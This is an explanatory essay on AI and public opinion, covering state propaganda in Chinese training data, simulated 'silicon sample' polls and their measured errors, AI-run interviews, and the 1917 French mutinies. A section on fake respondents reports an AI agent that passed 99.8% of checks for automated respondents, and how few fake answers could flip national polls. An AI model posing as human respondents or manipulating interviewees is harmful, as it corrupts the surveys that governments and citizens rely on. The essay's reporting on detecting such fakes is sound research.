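If a government asks a language model what its people think, the answer may partly reflect text the government wrote, because models learn from such text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese web text used to train language models. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24% for some topics. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the material had spread through other websites.

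Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a model whose weights are public, on three kinds of Chinese text: news the state had scripted, other state-controlled news about similar events, and ordinary web text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered more favourably about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other texts also made its answers more favourable, but by less. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese.

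To test whether commercial models behaved similarly, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without labels, after they had been translated into one language. They chose the answer to the question in Chinese as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose each answer about equally often. A comparison of 37 other countries found that models gave more favourable answers in the local language where the press was less free.

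The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and companies do not disclose how they train commercial models. People who write in Chinese may also think better of the Chinese government than people who write in English, which would produce the same gap without any propaganda. Propaganda is still probably part of the explanation, because scripted news had a larger effect in the training experiment than other news about the same events. The results for commercial models also held when Waight and colleagues tested newer models.

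American chatbots can also be reluctant to help people protest against such governments. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about speech, asked ten commercial models to write pamphlets and limericks criticising governments, and reasons to join protests, as if for a user in Australia. The models were much more willing to criticise governments in countries such as Chile, Japan and Britain than in China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand (Tang 2026, *Meta Oversight Board study*). The board could not establish the cause, but suggested biases in the training data or companies' caution about legal risk.

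An official in Beijing who asked such a model about public opinion would not be able to tell from its answers how many people had stayed silent. Polish pollsters in 1984 could at least count the people who refused an interview. The model produces fluent answers for everybody, including people who were afraid to speak, and those answers are based partly on the newspapers of the government they feared.

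## Polls answered by simulated people

A government that asks a chatbot what its people think gets one blended answer. A more careful method is to have a language model answer a survey thousands of times, each time as a different kind of person would. Researchers call this silicon sampling, and call the imaginary people simulated respondents or digital twins. It appeals to pollsters because it costs very little and real people have become hard to reach. Only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, according to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026).

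Simile, whose customers survey digital twins instead of running ordinary market research, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a $2 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). Some of these products also have uses in politics. *An Oklahoma consulting firm is selling an AI tool* (Ramos, 2026) describes one that its makers call the "Brains of Oklahomans". In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab discusses research on whether simulated focus groups can give political parties reliable information.

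### How a simulated poll is made

In the simplest version, a researcher writes a short description of a person, such as a 39-year-old Hispanic man in Florida who has some college education, leans Republican and voted for Donald Trump in 2024. The researcher gives an AI model the description and a survey question, and the model predicts his answer. The researcher repeats this for everyone in the sample and counts the answers.

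Morris and colleagues published their work through Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in simulated surveys failing. They still tried to build the best simulated poll they could, which they named THESEUS. They first drew 1,000 adult citizens from the American Community Survey, a large official survey, so that each simulated person had the age, sex, race, schooling, income and home area of a real one. They then added facts about the area, such as its median income and how it voted in 2020.

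The official survey does not ask about politics, so they had to estimate, or impute, each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. They used statistical models trained on about 15,000 interviews with real people to learn how such attitudes vary with age, race, place and so on.

They then gave each profile to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, written as a completed interview. One profile described a Black man aged 45 to 64 in South Carolina, with no more than a high school diploma and an income below $25,000. He was a very liberal independent who had not voted in 2024 and got his news from television. They asked the model to reason about how such a person would see politics, then give a probability for each possible answer to 16 questions.

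Finally, they weighted the simulated people, as pollsters do with real ones, so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the population. For example, suppose people without a degree make up 50% of the sample but 60% of adults. If their average chance of disapproving of the president is 60% and everyone else's is 40%, the poll would show 50% disapproval without weighting and 52% with it.

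Asking a model for probabilities avoids a fault in asking it for single answers. If a model estimates that 70% of moderates support a policy but has to choose one answer for each simulated moderate, it will choose "support" nearly every time, and moderates will seem almost unanimous. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found that GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, often gave the same answer in all 20 attempts at a question. When they instead asked it to estimate how a whole group's answers would divide, the result was closer to a real survey in 77% of 1,680 comparisons and took a twentieth of the queries.

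The instructions for THESEUS also included rough figures for how many people answer "don't know", such as 18% to 35% on unfamiliar policies. The researchers had therefore partly assumed how many people have no opinion, which a real poll would measure.

### Tests against real surveys

Hopes for simulated polls began in 2023, when Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early language model, short biographies of thousands of people from a long-running academic election survey. Its predictions matched their votes about 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* The biographies included each person's party, which makes a vote fairly easy to guess. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied far less than real people's, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

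By June 2026, Verasight had published four studies of political and social opinion and one on brands and products. The first, Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, found average errors of between 4 and 23 percentage points, depending on the model. One model missed Trump's approval rating by only about four points, but its figures for Black and Hispanic respondents were off by roughly 15. It also classed about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump as supporters. On an unfamiliar question about housing, it put the wrong answer in the lead, and almost no simulated person said "don't know".

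Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, then added people's voting records and their opinion of Trump's tariffs, and used a newer model. These changes improved the results on some questions and worsened them on others. The third study, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), compared 2,000 real people with 2,000 simulated ones on 52 questions. The average error was 14.5 points. It was smallest on politics, at 12.1 points, and largest on health care, at 23.4.

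Simulated answers to a question about people's own experience of inadequate medical care were off by 30 points. On questions that let people tick several answers, simulated respondents ignored many common ones. In one case, 40% of real people chose an option that no simulated respondent chose. A government that gave simulated citizens such a list and asked what was wrong in their town could miss one of the most common complaints.

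THESEUS, the fourth study, did much better, with an average error of 6.6 points. The table gives the average gap between the simulated and real percentages across the possible answers to each question.

| Question | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Whether the military operation in Iran is a good use of money | 4.6 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
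| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| Taxes and spending in the federal budget | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the strike on Venezuela | 12.8 |

The errors on the first two questions are close to what a second real poll of 1,000 people would produce by chance. Morris and colleagues explain that party, ideology and past vote determine most people's answers to these questions, and that models were trained on thousands of polls about them. The error on Iran was modest even though the question was also about a recent event, presumably because people judge a president's war largely by whether they support the president. A new event is hardest to simulate when party loyalty is a poor predictor of how people will react. Whether someone had heard of the Venezuelan strike depended on what news they had happened to see.

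Going from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the error of THESEUS only from 6.8 points to 6.7, because every simulated person shared the models' mistakes. In a real poll, ten times as many people should cut the random error by about two thirds. Combining answers from GPT and Anthropic's Claude did not improve accuracy either. Roughly half of the error came from the imputed attitudes and half from the language model.

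The errors were larger within each group than in the national figures: 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents. Simulated Democrats and Republicans were both too moderate, so their errors partly cancelled out nationally. For example, if an electorate were split equally between the two parties, and 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans disapproved of the president, a simulation that put these figures at 82% and 23% would still get the national figure of 52.5% right. But it would suggest that nearly a quarter of the president's own party disapproved, when only a tenth did.

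Giving a model the news did not reliably improve its answers about new events in two studies. When Morris and colleagues gave simulated people a news briefing, most answers got worse, because the simulated people all took it as a guide to what they should think and became too alike. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used daily forecasts that nine versions of language models had made during the 2024 election campaign. All nine overstated how many people liked Kamala Harris, and those with internet access were not consistently more accurate. These were older models answering a plain question, but even a well-informed model has to guess how the public will react to the news.

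### Elections the models had not seen

Most of these tests favour the simulations, because a model may already have had access to the results of the survey it is meant to reproduce. The midterm elections of November 2026 offered a fairer test. Five weeks before the vote, Verasight used GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's newest models, to simulate voters in 14 competitive Senate races. The simulations' forecasts of the winning margin were off by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages on the same day, on a measure that gives more weight to large errors. The simulations picked the winner in nine races and the polls in ten. The simulations were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

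A separate simulation of the House elections erred in the other direction. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, gave their simulated voters biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, news to read. The simulation put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead nationally, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. According to Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, the Democrats were on course to win by about 14 points, so the simulation had overstated their lead by about five points and the polls had understated it by about as much.

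Simulated voters did not do much worse than real polls in these elections, which is arguably impressive for such a cheap method. But elections suit the method unusually well because votes depend so much on party. One simulation also leaned towards the Republicans and the other towards the Democrats, so a user could not correct the next one by assuming a constant bias. Morris attributes most of the real polls' error to wrong guesses about who would vote, and those guesses are also a kind of modelling.

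### Predicting answers in Taiwan

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model that knows some of a person's opinions can predict the others. The researchers used a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan, taken after the January 2024 elections. They gave three models each person's answers to 28 questions and asked them to predict the answers to 14 others.

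The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer and 58.3% for an ordinary statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same questions. Accuracy varied widely by subject.

| What the models had to predict | Language models, average | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 67% | 66% |
| How well the government handled Covid | 63% | 66% |
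| Economic outlook for the next year | 44% | 52% |
| How much the person likes the ruling party | 30% | 41% |
| Independence or unification with China | 23% | 56% |

The last two questions used scales from 0 to 10, so an exact match was harder than on a question with four answers. That does not explain the whole gap on independence, since the statistical model was tested on the same scale. Ku and colleagues suspect that a single number poorly captures people's views on Taiwan's status, and that safety training may make models cautious about the subject. But removing this training improved one model's answers on independence and worsened another's.

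The researchers also told the language models how the whole population had answered each question. This is reasonable in a test of whether a model can tell one person from another. But the 52% is weak evidence of how well a model would do on a new complaint, because the overall figure is what a government would be trying to find out.

### Simulated opinion reported as real

Readers of a poll may not know that its respondents were simulated. On 19 March 2026 the news site Axios published *Olivia Walton*, an interview with the founder of a maternal health centre at Heartland Forward, an Arkansas nonprofit. The interview cited findings that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The findings came from Aaru, a company that simulates people with AI, but the story did not originally mention this, according to Weatherby and Recht's *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling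 for Good*. Axios then added a note that Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm".

Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) stated that 88% of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem, and that nearly 60% of respondents reported that they or someone close to them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Simulated respondents have no such experiences, so the second figure was a forecast of what real people would report. The document described Aaru's approach as free of problems such as bias and tired respondents, but did not compare its results with real people's answers. In Verasight's tests, simulated answers were least accurate on health care, and personal experience was among the hardest things to predict. Aaru uses a different system, which may be better, but readers cannot tell from the poll's figures.

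Twelve days after the first story, a local edition of Axios repeated the 88% figure in *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026), attributing it to the nonprofit without mentioning simulation. Readers would have had to find the original document to learn that no pollster had interviewed anyone.

50+1 (2026), an American site that averages polls and has links to Morris, responded by excluding any poll with simulated respondents, even if real people answered part of it. Its main statistical reason was that averaging helps when pollsters make different mistakes, but simulations trained on the same text are likely to make the same ones. If simulations learn from polls and pollsters then mix simulated answers into their results, the polls and simulations will also seem to confirm each other.

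Politicians, like journalists, can be fooled by fake polls. In a separate case that summer, a 21-year-old graduate made up survey results and published them under the name Median Strategies. One fake poll gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead in the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, but David Crowley won by half a point. The mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, cited another online as evidence of momentum and later deleted the post, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026).

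Published polls in Poland helped show citizens how many others shared their discontent. A published simulation could instead hide discontent. If it showed that most people were satisfied with a policy, unhappy citizens and the government might both conclude that few people were unhappy.

### Warnings about things nobody has asked about

A government needs warning of complaints it has not thought to ask about more than it needs help finding out whether its supporters still support it. Simulated polls are most accurate on questions pollsters can already answer. They are least accurate on unfamiliar questions, personal experience and people without firm party loyalties, and a new grievance often involves all three.

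British opinion swung heavily against the poll tax in the second half of 1987. A simulation based on everything written up to that June might have missed this change entirely. Or it might have caught some of it, because a census profile records how many adults live in a home, which largely determined who would lose money. It could hardly have predicted how many people would refuse to pay, since that depended partly on what they saw their neighbours do.

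In other cases, a census profile would not help. A model could not work out from the age and income of a gravedigger at Rwampara hospital that the wages had not arrived. People risk nothing by lying in an anonymous poll, but they at least know whether they have been paid. In a country that censors its media, the model would also have learned from the government's own articles.

Governments may know little about the same groups that simulations represent badly. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling (2026)* cites an earlier study in Singapore that found simulations more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people than for others. Gong and colleagues found no such difference between white and non-white Americans, although they used only those two racial categories. Their model was worst at predicting the average opinion of conservatives.

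### Simulations as forecasts

Most researchers who favour simulated polls regard them as forecasts to combine with interviews of real people, and do not claim that they can replace polls. Ku and colleagues think this is the most promising use in the near future. Gong and colleagues suggest how to divide the work between simulation and interviews. Using only a question's wording and the group being simulated, their forecasting model could predict about half of the variation in the size of the language model's error on questions it had not seen. A pollster could therefore rely on simulation where the expected error is small and send interviewers where it is large.

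This would save money on familiar subjects. But the study used 84 questions on established political issues from a 2022 survey, and left out questions about knowledge and personal experience. The language model's training data ran to October 2023, so it may have included summaries of that survey. The method may well flag an unfamiliar question as risky, but nobody has shown that it can do so for a new grievance.

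We can judge a forecast by how many people a random poll would need to interview to be equally accurate. When opinion is evenly divided, a random poll of *n* people has a typical error of 50/√*n* percentage points. A forecast with a typical error of 8 points is therefore as accurate as a poll of about 39 people, however many simulated people took part. If the typical error is only 2.5 points, as it might be for presidential approval, the forecast is as accurate as a poll of 400.

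Combining a model's forecast with a real poll can make the estimate worse. In an invented example, a forecast puts opposition to a new policy at 30%, while a poll of 100 real people finds 50%. If their typical errors are 8 and 5 points, the standard formula gives the poll 72% of the weight and produces a combined estimate of 44%. If the policy has caused a new grievance that the model doesn't account for, this estimate is worse than the poll's.

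But the government could also look at the gap between the two figures. If both methods were working as usual, a gap of 20 points or more would occur only about one time in 30, so officials would have good reason to investigate. They would use the simulation to set their expectations and treat a large departure from it in real people's answers as a warning, much as the size of the Leipzig crowds mattered because people had expected fewer marchers.

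Interviews can also improve the simulations. In a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, which Ku and colleagues describe, language models received the transcript of a two-hour interview with each participant. They predicted that person's survey answers about 85% as accurately as the person could repeat them later. Simulations based on census profiles have been far less accurate, but the interview method requires each person to agree to talk for two hours.

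## Interviews conducted by AI

One interviewer working full time would need about a year to talk to 1,000 people for two hours each. AI can hold all 1,000 conversations on the same day. Unlike simulated respondents, the people interviewed know whether their wages have arrived. A government could use such interviews to learn of grievances that no pollster had thought to ask about.

### How an AI interviewer works

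Researchers first write a guide that sets the topic, opening question and rules of the conversation. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, published one that other researchers can adapt. In it, they instruct a language model to ask up to about 30 questions, one at a time, to press for concrete examples and never to suggest an answer. At each turn the model receives these instructions and the conversation so far, then writes the next question. Most systems use text chat, but *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes one that combines speech recognition, a language model and a synthetic voice to interview people by phone.

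The main advantage of AI interviews over an ordinary survey is that they can include follow-up questions. Someone might write only that the local clinic is no good. If the AI then asked what happened on their last visit, the same person might explain that the clinic has had no insulin since March.

Few officials could read thousands of transcripts, so a language model also codes them, or sorts them by content. Geiecke and Jaravel's system reads one transcript at a time, records whether the person mentions a given subject, and justifies its decision in a sentence. Its agreement with human coders was about 84% as high as their agreement with each other. Britain's government has a similar tool, Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations.

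Asking a model for an overall impression is riskier. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) asked a model to summarise why some Americans wanted undocumented immigrants to be able to stay. One summary rated family and humanitarian concerns as highly prevalent, although under 14% of supporters had raised them. It gave only a medium rating to having no criminal record, a condition that almost half had mentioned. A minister who read only that summary would have seen a good list of reasons but been misled about which were most common.

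### Anthropic's interviews with its own users

The largest example comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. For one week in December 2025, it invited users whose accounts were at least two weeks old to talk to a version of Claude set up as an interviewer. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked what they would want AI to do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had taken a step towards it, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their values.

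The most common wish was to do better or more meaningful work (19%). Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what it would give them, they described time with their families. About 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. The most common worries were that AI is unreliable (27%), that it threatens jobs and the economy (22%) and that people will lose control over their own decisions (22%). Overall, 67% viewed AI positively.

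The interviews did not include people who had never used AI, people who had tried Claude and given up, or users who ignored the invitation. Nearly half of the participants lived in North America or Western Europe, and only about 2,000 lived in sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia. Anthropic also notes that the interviewer asked about hopes before fears, which may have made people dwell on the positive.

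At about the same time, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 people from the wider American public through the polling company YouGov. Anthropic (2026) found that 64% worried about AI causing job losses, whereas only about 25% of the North Americans it interviewed had raised jobs or the economy. Some of the gap came from who took part, since 70% of people who did not use AI were worried, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. But 54% is more than twice 25%, so most of the gap probably came from the format. The survey listed 20 possible harms, while the interviewees had to think of their own. Interviews are good at showing what is on people's minds, but they can badly understate how many would agree with a complaint if someone mentioned it.

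Claude conducted the interviews for Anthropic, the company that makes it. Some people criticised Claude during the interviews, including one who said it had reinforced a distorted view of their family, but people may still have softened their answers or flattered themselves. In an earlier trial with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic (2025) found that 65% described AI mainly as helping them with their work and 35% as doing it for them. In its records of how people used Claude, the two kinds of use were about equal. The records covered different people, so this comparison is only a rough check on honesty.

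### Human and AI interviewers compared

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a human or an AI interviewer. The students knew which kind of interviewer they had, and both groups typed their answers into the same chat interface. The interviews were about times when the students had needed help with their studies. The human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and the AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own computers.

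| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Average length of an answer, in characters | 112 | 150 |
| Average text per interview, in characters | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Time taken to ask the next question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| How specific the answers were, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

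The AI collected more text in about the same time, mainly because it asked more questions. With so few students, the differences in specificity and answer length could easily be due to chance, and human interviewers could still be up to 0.7 points better on specificity. On the first day the AI repeated itself and went off topic, so the researchers discarded its four interviews and revised the system.

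Only students interviewed by the AI used the button for skipping questions. They may have found it less awkward to refuse a machine, or they may have grown tired of so many questions. If refusing a machine is easier, the skipped questions could be useful to a government, much as refusals were to the Polish researchers who counted them.

Better models may conduct better interviews. Geiecke and Jaravel had eight doctoral students in sociology grade transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each interview. The graders scored each transcript out of five, compared with what an expert could have achieved by text chat. An AI that spoke aloud scored 3.9, face-to-face human interviewers 3.6, an AI using text 3.2 and humans using text 2.8. When the graders compared the same transcripts with what an expert could have done in person, the face-to-face interviewers came first, with 3.6 to the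 speaking AI's 3.4. Each figure is based on only 15 to 17 transcripts, so the order could easily change in a larger test.

Interviews can also distinguish people who give the same answer to a poll. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) analysed AI interviews about migration with 571 people in Germany, who also answered standard survey questions. Supporters of the Social Democrats and of the liberal FDP were fairly close on an 11-point scale of how far to restrict immigration, averaging 5.2 and about 6.5. But social cohesion made up 19% of what the Social Democrats' supporters talked about, compared with 9% for the FDP's supporters. A government that knew only the two averages might offer both groups the same compromise and satisfy neither.

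The researchers randomly assigned 1,039 people to speak, type or choose between the two. They lost about a quarter of the participants because people had to type in an identification number and those records could not be matched afterwards. Others dropped out, especially those told to speak. People who spoke produced about 609 words on average and people who typed about 300, and typed answers got shorter after roughly the tenth exchange. Participants rated the interview as more engaging than the survey, but many said they would prefer an ordinary survey next time. A government that interviewed people every month might soon hear mainly from those who enjoy talking.

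### Explaining an opinion can change it

In December 2024 Austin and colleagues randomly divided 2,243 Americans into five groups. Some answered fixed questions about immigration and tariffs, some also had to say why, and the rest talked to an AI interviewer before, after or instead of answering the fixed questions. People who talked to the AI used more than twice as many words as those who were simply asked why, and gave an average of about 0.7 more reasons on each subject. They were almost as satisfied as those who had not talked to it, although their interviews took roughly twice as long.

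The researchers asked the fixed questions again at the end. People who had explained their first answers to the AI were 13 percentage points more likely to change their answer on immigration than people who had explained nothing, and 8 points more likely on tariffs. Their views also became slightly more extreme, by 0.064 of a step on a seven-point scale for immigration and 0.045 for tariffs. A shift of 0.064 is equivalent to about one person in 16 moving a step further from the middle while everyone else stayed put.

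Simply asking "why?" produced similar shifts, 0.057 and 0.024, although these were small enough to be chance. The polarisation may therefore come from having to justify an opinion, regardless of who asks. The effect was larger on one issue among people who talked to the AI before answering for the first time. They were 0.35 of a step more favourable to letting undocumented immigrants stay, but there was no such effect on tariffs.

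The interviews still have value despite these changes, since an opinion that someone has thought through may predict their behaviour better than a snap answer. But a government could cheat by telling its AI interviewer to push back against people's opinions every time and then reporting the opinions they held at the end. The researchers told their AI to stay neutral, and it seems to have pushed back in at most about 5% of interviews.

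### Would people speak frankly to the state?

Some people talk more freely to a machine. Geiecke and Jaravel used an AI to interview a sample of Americans about what gave their lives meaning, and 43% said they would choose an AI again, 19% would rather have a human, and the rest did not mind. Several said they could be honest without anyone judging them, and French voters interviewed a week before the 2024 legislative election gave the same reason. However, *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports that participants had mixed views about the absence of a human, and advises researchers not to rely on AI interviews alone for sensitive topics.

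People are less embarrassed talking to a machine because they worry less about being judged. But a machine doesn't help people who fear whoever keeps the record, and it may make matters worse. An interviewer in Poland in 1984 might have noted down very little, whereas an AI interview leaves a full transcript that the police can search years later. Removing the speaker's name may not protect them. Anthropic published the transcripts of its trial with professionals, 125 of them scientists. The computer scientist Tianshi Li then used AI models with web search to link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to particular publications.

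Most published experiments on AI interviewers come from the United States and Western Europe, where participants had little to fear from the researchers. There appears to be no published test of how frankly people in a dictatorship talk to an AI interviewer run by their own government. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary surveys that use list experiments, which let researchers ask a dangerous question without learning any one person's answer.

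In a list experiment, researchers show half of the sample three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.5, researchers estimate that about 60% of people support the president. Hiding individual answers makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way, compared with 3 for asking all 1,000 people directly.

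| Who asked what | Support when asked directly | Support in the list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick: the Chinese Communist Party | over 90% | 50% to 70% |
| Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues: Vladimir Putin, early 2015 | nearly 90% | about 80% |
| Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub: Russia's war in Ukraine, April 2022 | 68% | 53% |

Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg also found gaps of about 25 points on four measures of support for the Chinese government. Fear does not explain all of these gaps. Frye and colleagues, who found larger gaps for Putin in later work than in 2015, warned that people tend to undercount when a list is longer, which lowers estimated agreement even with harmless statements. But some frightened people probably hide their views in list experiments too, so the true gap could be larger.

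If direct questions overstate support for the Chinese government by 20 points or more, an official AI interviewer would probably do no better, and its results would look more convincing because they came with fluent reasons. List experiments protect people because they give only a number, which reveals almost nothing about them. A long conversation can't protect them in this way, because the details that make it useful, such as which clinic ran out of insulin, also help to identify the speaker. Changing who asks might help more than changing the technology. In Poland in the 1980s, people refused interviews with academics far less often than interviews with the state's polling centre.

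### Fake respondents

AI can also answer survey questions. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in online surveys and passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers, at about five cents each, could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. In a poll of 1,500 people, for example, a one-point lead is 15 people, so 16 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. According to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), researchers can no longer assume that "a coherent response is a human response".

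Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey when someone gives it the link. Large survey companies track each participant's devices and past answers, so an agent would have to build up a believable history undetected. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can check the results. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. Their objection was fair in February 2026, but agents have since become much better at long tasks of this kind.

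Surveys completed entirely by an AI agent are still hard to detect. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that existing methods, given one human and one agent, picked out the agent about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A new method, which looks for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, raised this to 75%.

Governments were receiving fake public responses before capable AI agents existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for the public's views on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including more than 7.7 million submitted by one college student. Officials could also fake public contentment. A Chinese county leader who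 might once have reported a false harvest could now make up 10,000 satisfied residents, each with a plausible life story.

Checking that every respondent is a real person, for instance against an identity card, would keep out fake respondents, but it would also tell the government who said what, so people would be less frank. An independent body could check identities and keep them from the government, if people trusted it to do so. Strikes have never needed such checks, because nobody can fake the absence of several thousand workers from a shipyard.

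### Hearing a complaint and having to act on it

Even if everyone interviewed were real and completely frank, the government would still have to judge which of their many complaints, most of them true, mattered most. In practice, people who are mildly annoyed and people who are desperate can both say that a policy is ruining their lives, and anyone who expects the answers to decide where money goes has a reason to exaggerate. A 15-minute interview takes more effort than ticking a box, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a month's wages in a strike.

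Interviews can partly overcome this, because detailed complaints are easier to check than a rating out of ten. If a hospital worker says the June bonus never came, an official can check the payroll. Answers in AI interviews can also match what people do. Geiecke and Jaravel cite work by Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland, who used AI to interview people about why they did not invest in shares and found that the answers predicted choices they reported eight months later. But an interview, like a poll, would still be a poor guide to whether people will pay a future tax.

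A government could understand every complaint perfectly and still decide to do nothing. If an AI had interviewed the staff at Rwampara hospital in June 2026, the Congolese government could have learned how angry they were without the hospital closing during an epidemic, which would have been better for the patients. But the transcripts would also have been easier to ignore than the closure. The staff were still protesting about late pay in August, even after the stoppage, so it seems unlikely that a report would have brought the money sooner.

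Frank interviews might even weaken people who want to refuse. A government that knew how angry each town was could concede just enough to the towns closest to revolt and nothing to the others. The Chinese counties that cut public services after introducing digital surveillance suggest that some officials would use the information this way. Anthropic has a commercial reason to listen to its users because they can cancel their subscriptions, but most citizens cannot leave their country nearly as easily.

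Interviews also happen in private. The 80,508 people who talked to Claude in the same week couldn't see that others shared their worries until Anthropic published its results the following March, with quotations selected by Claude and reviewed by staff. Marchers in Leipzig in 1989 could see how many others had turned out as they marched. A government could reduce this difference by letting an independent body run the interviews and publish the results on a fixed date, whatever the findings. Publication would make citizens' discontent common knowledge, and is the part of the arrangement a nervous government would most want to avoid.

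Neither publication nor a duty to reply obliges a government to change anything. The British government promises to respond to any petition on Parliament's website that gets 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers debating those that reach 100,000. In 2019 about six million people signed a petition asking the government to cancel Brexit. The government refused within days, and members of Parliament debated the petition the following week. Ministers had a respectable reason to refuse, since 17.4 million people had voted to leave the European Union in a referendum three years earlier, but they would have been just as free to refuse without a good reason.

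## The French mutinies of 1917 and AI systems that can refuse orders

Unlike a minister rejecting a petition, a general whose soldiers will not attack has to change the plan. By April 1917 the war had killed more than a million French soldiers. That month Robert Nivelle, who commanded the French armies on the Western Front, promised to break through the German line on the river Aisne within 48 hours. Planners expected about 10,000 casualties. The French suffered about 187,000 in just over three weeks and did not break through.

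### What the French army learned

Refusals began on 17 April and spread through dozens of divisions in May and June. Most of the mutineers stayed in the trenches and were willing to defend them but refused to attack. Two regiments elected spokesmen to petition for an end to the offensive. The men also wanted more leave and better food and lodging. Chemins de mémoire's *1917*, a French government history page, calls the refusals "soldiers' strikes" and says that pacifist and revolutionary ideas had no real influence on the men.

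Estimates of the scale depend on what one counts. The historian Guy Pedroncini, who studied the military archives in the 1960s, found mutinous episodes in 49 of the 113 infantry divisions, nine of them serious. Chemins de mémoire puts the share of divisions at two thirds. The educational site History Learning gives about 250 incidents and 35,000 men, or 1% of the army. The share of men can be this much smaller than the share of divisions because a division counts as mutinous even if most of its men obeyed. Spread over 49 divisions, 35,000 men would average about 700 per division.

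Philippe Pétain replaced Nivelle on 15 May. The army held more than 3,400 courts-martial, which passed between 500 and 629 death sentences. It carried out between 26 and about 50 of them, depending on the source. Pétain also suspended large offensives until tanks and American troops arrived. He gave the men more regular leave, improved their food and moved units out of the front line more often.

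Commanders already had the casualty lists, censors read samples of soldiers' letters, and several generals, including Pétain, had doubted Nivelle's plan before the offensive began. Commanders could tell from all this that the men were tired and angry, as they had been for much of the war, but they learned only from the mutinies at what point such men would stop obeying. Because the men refused one kind of order and obeyed another, commanders also learned that the army would still hold the line. If whole divisions had gone home, Pétain might have concluded that France had to make peace.

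Later events supported the narrower reading. General Paul Maistre, who took over the Sixth Army in May, cancelled a planned attack when his troops made clear they opposed it, and by June there was serious unrest in 11 of his 17 divisions. In October, after months of better treatment and with heavy artillery support, the same army attacked at La Malmaison and won.

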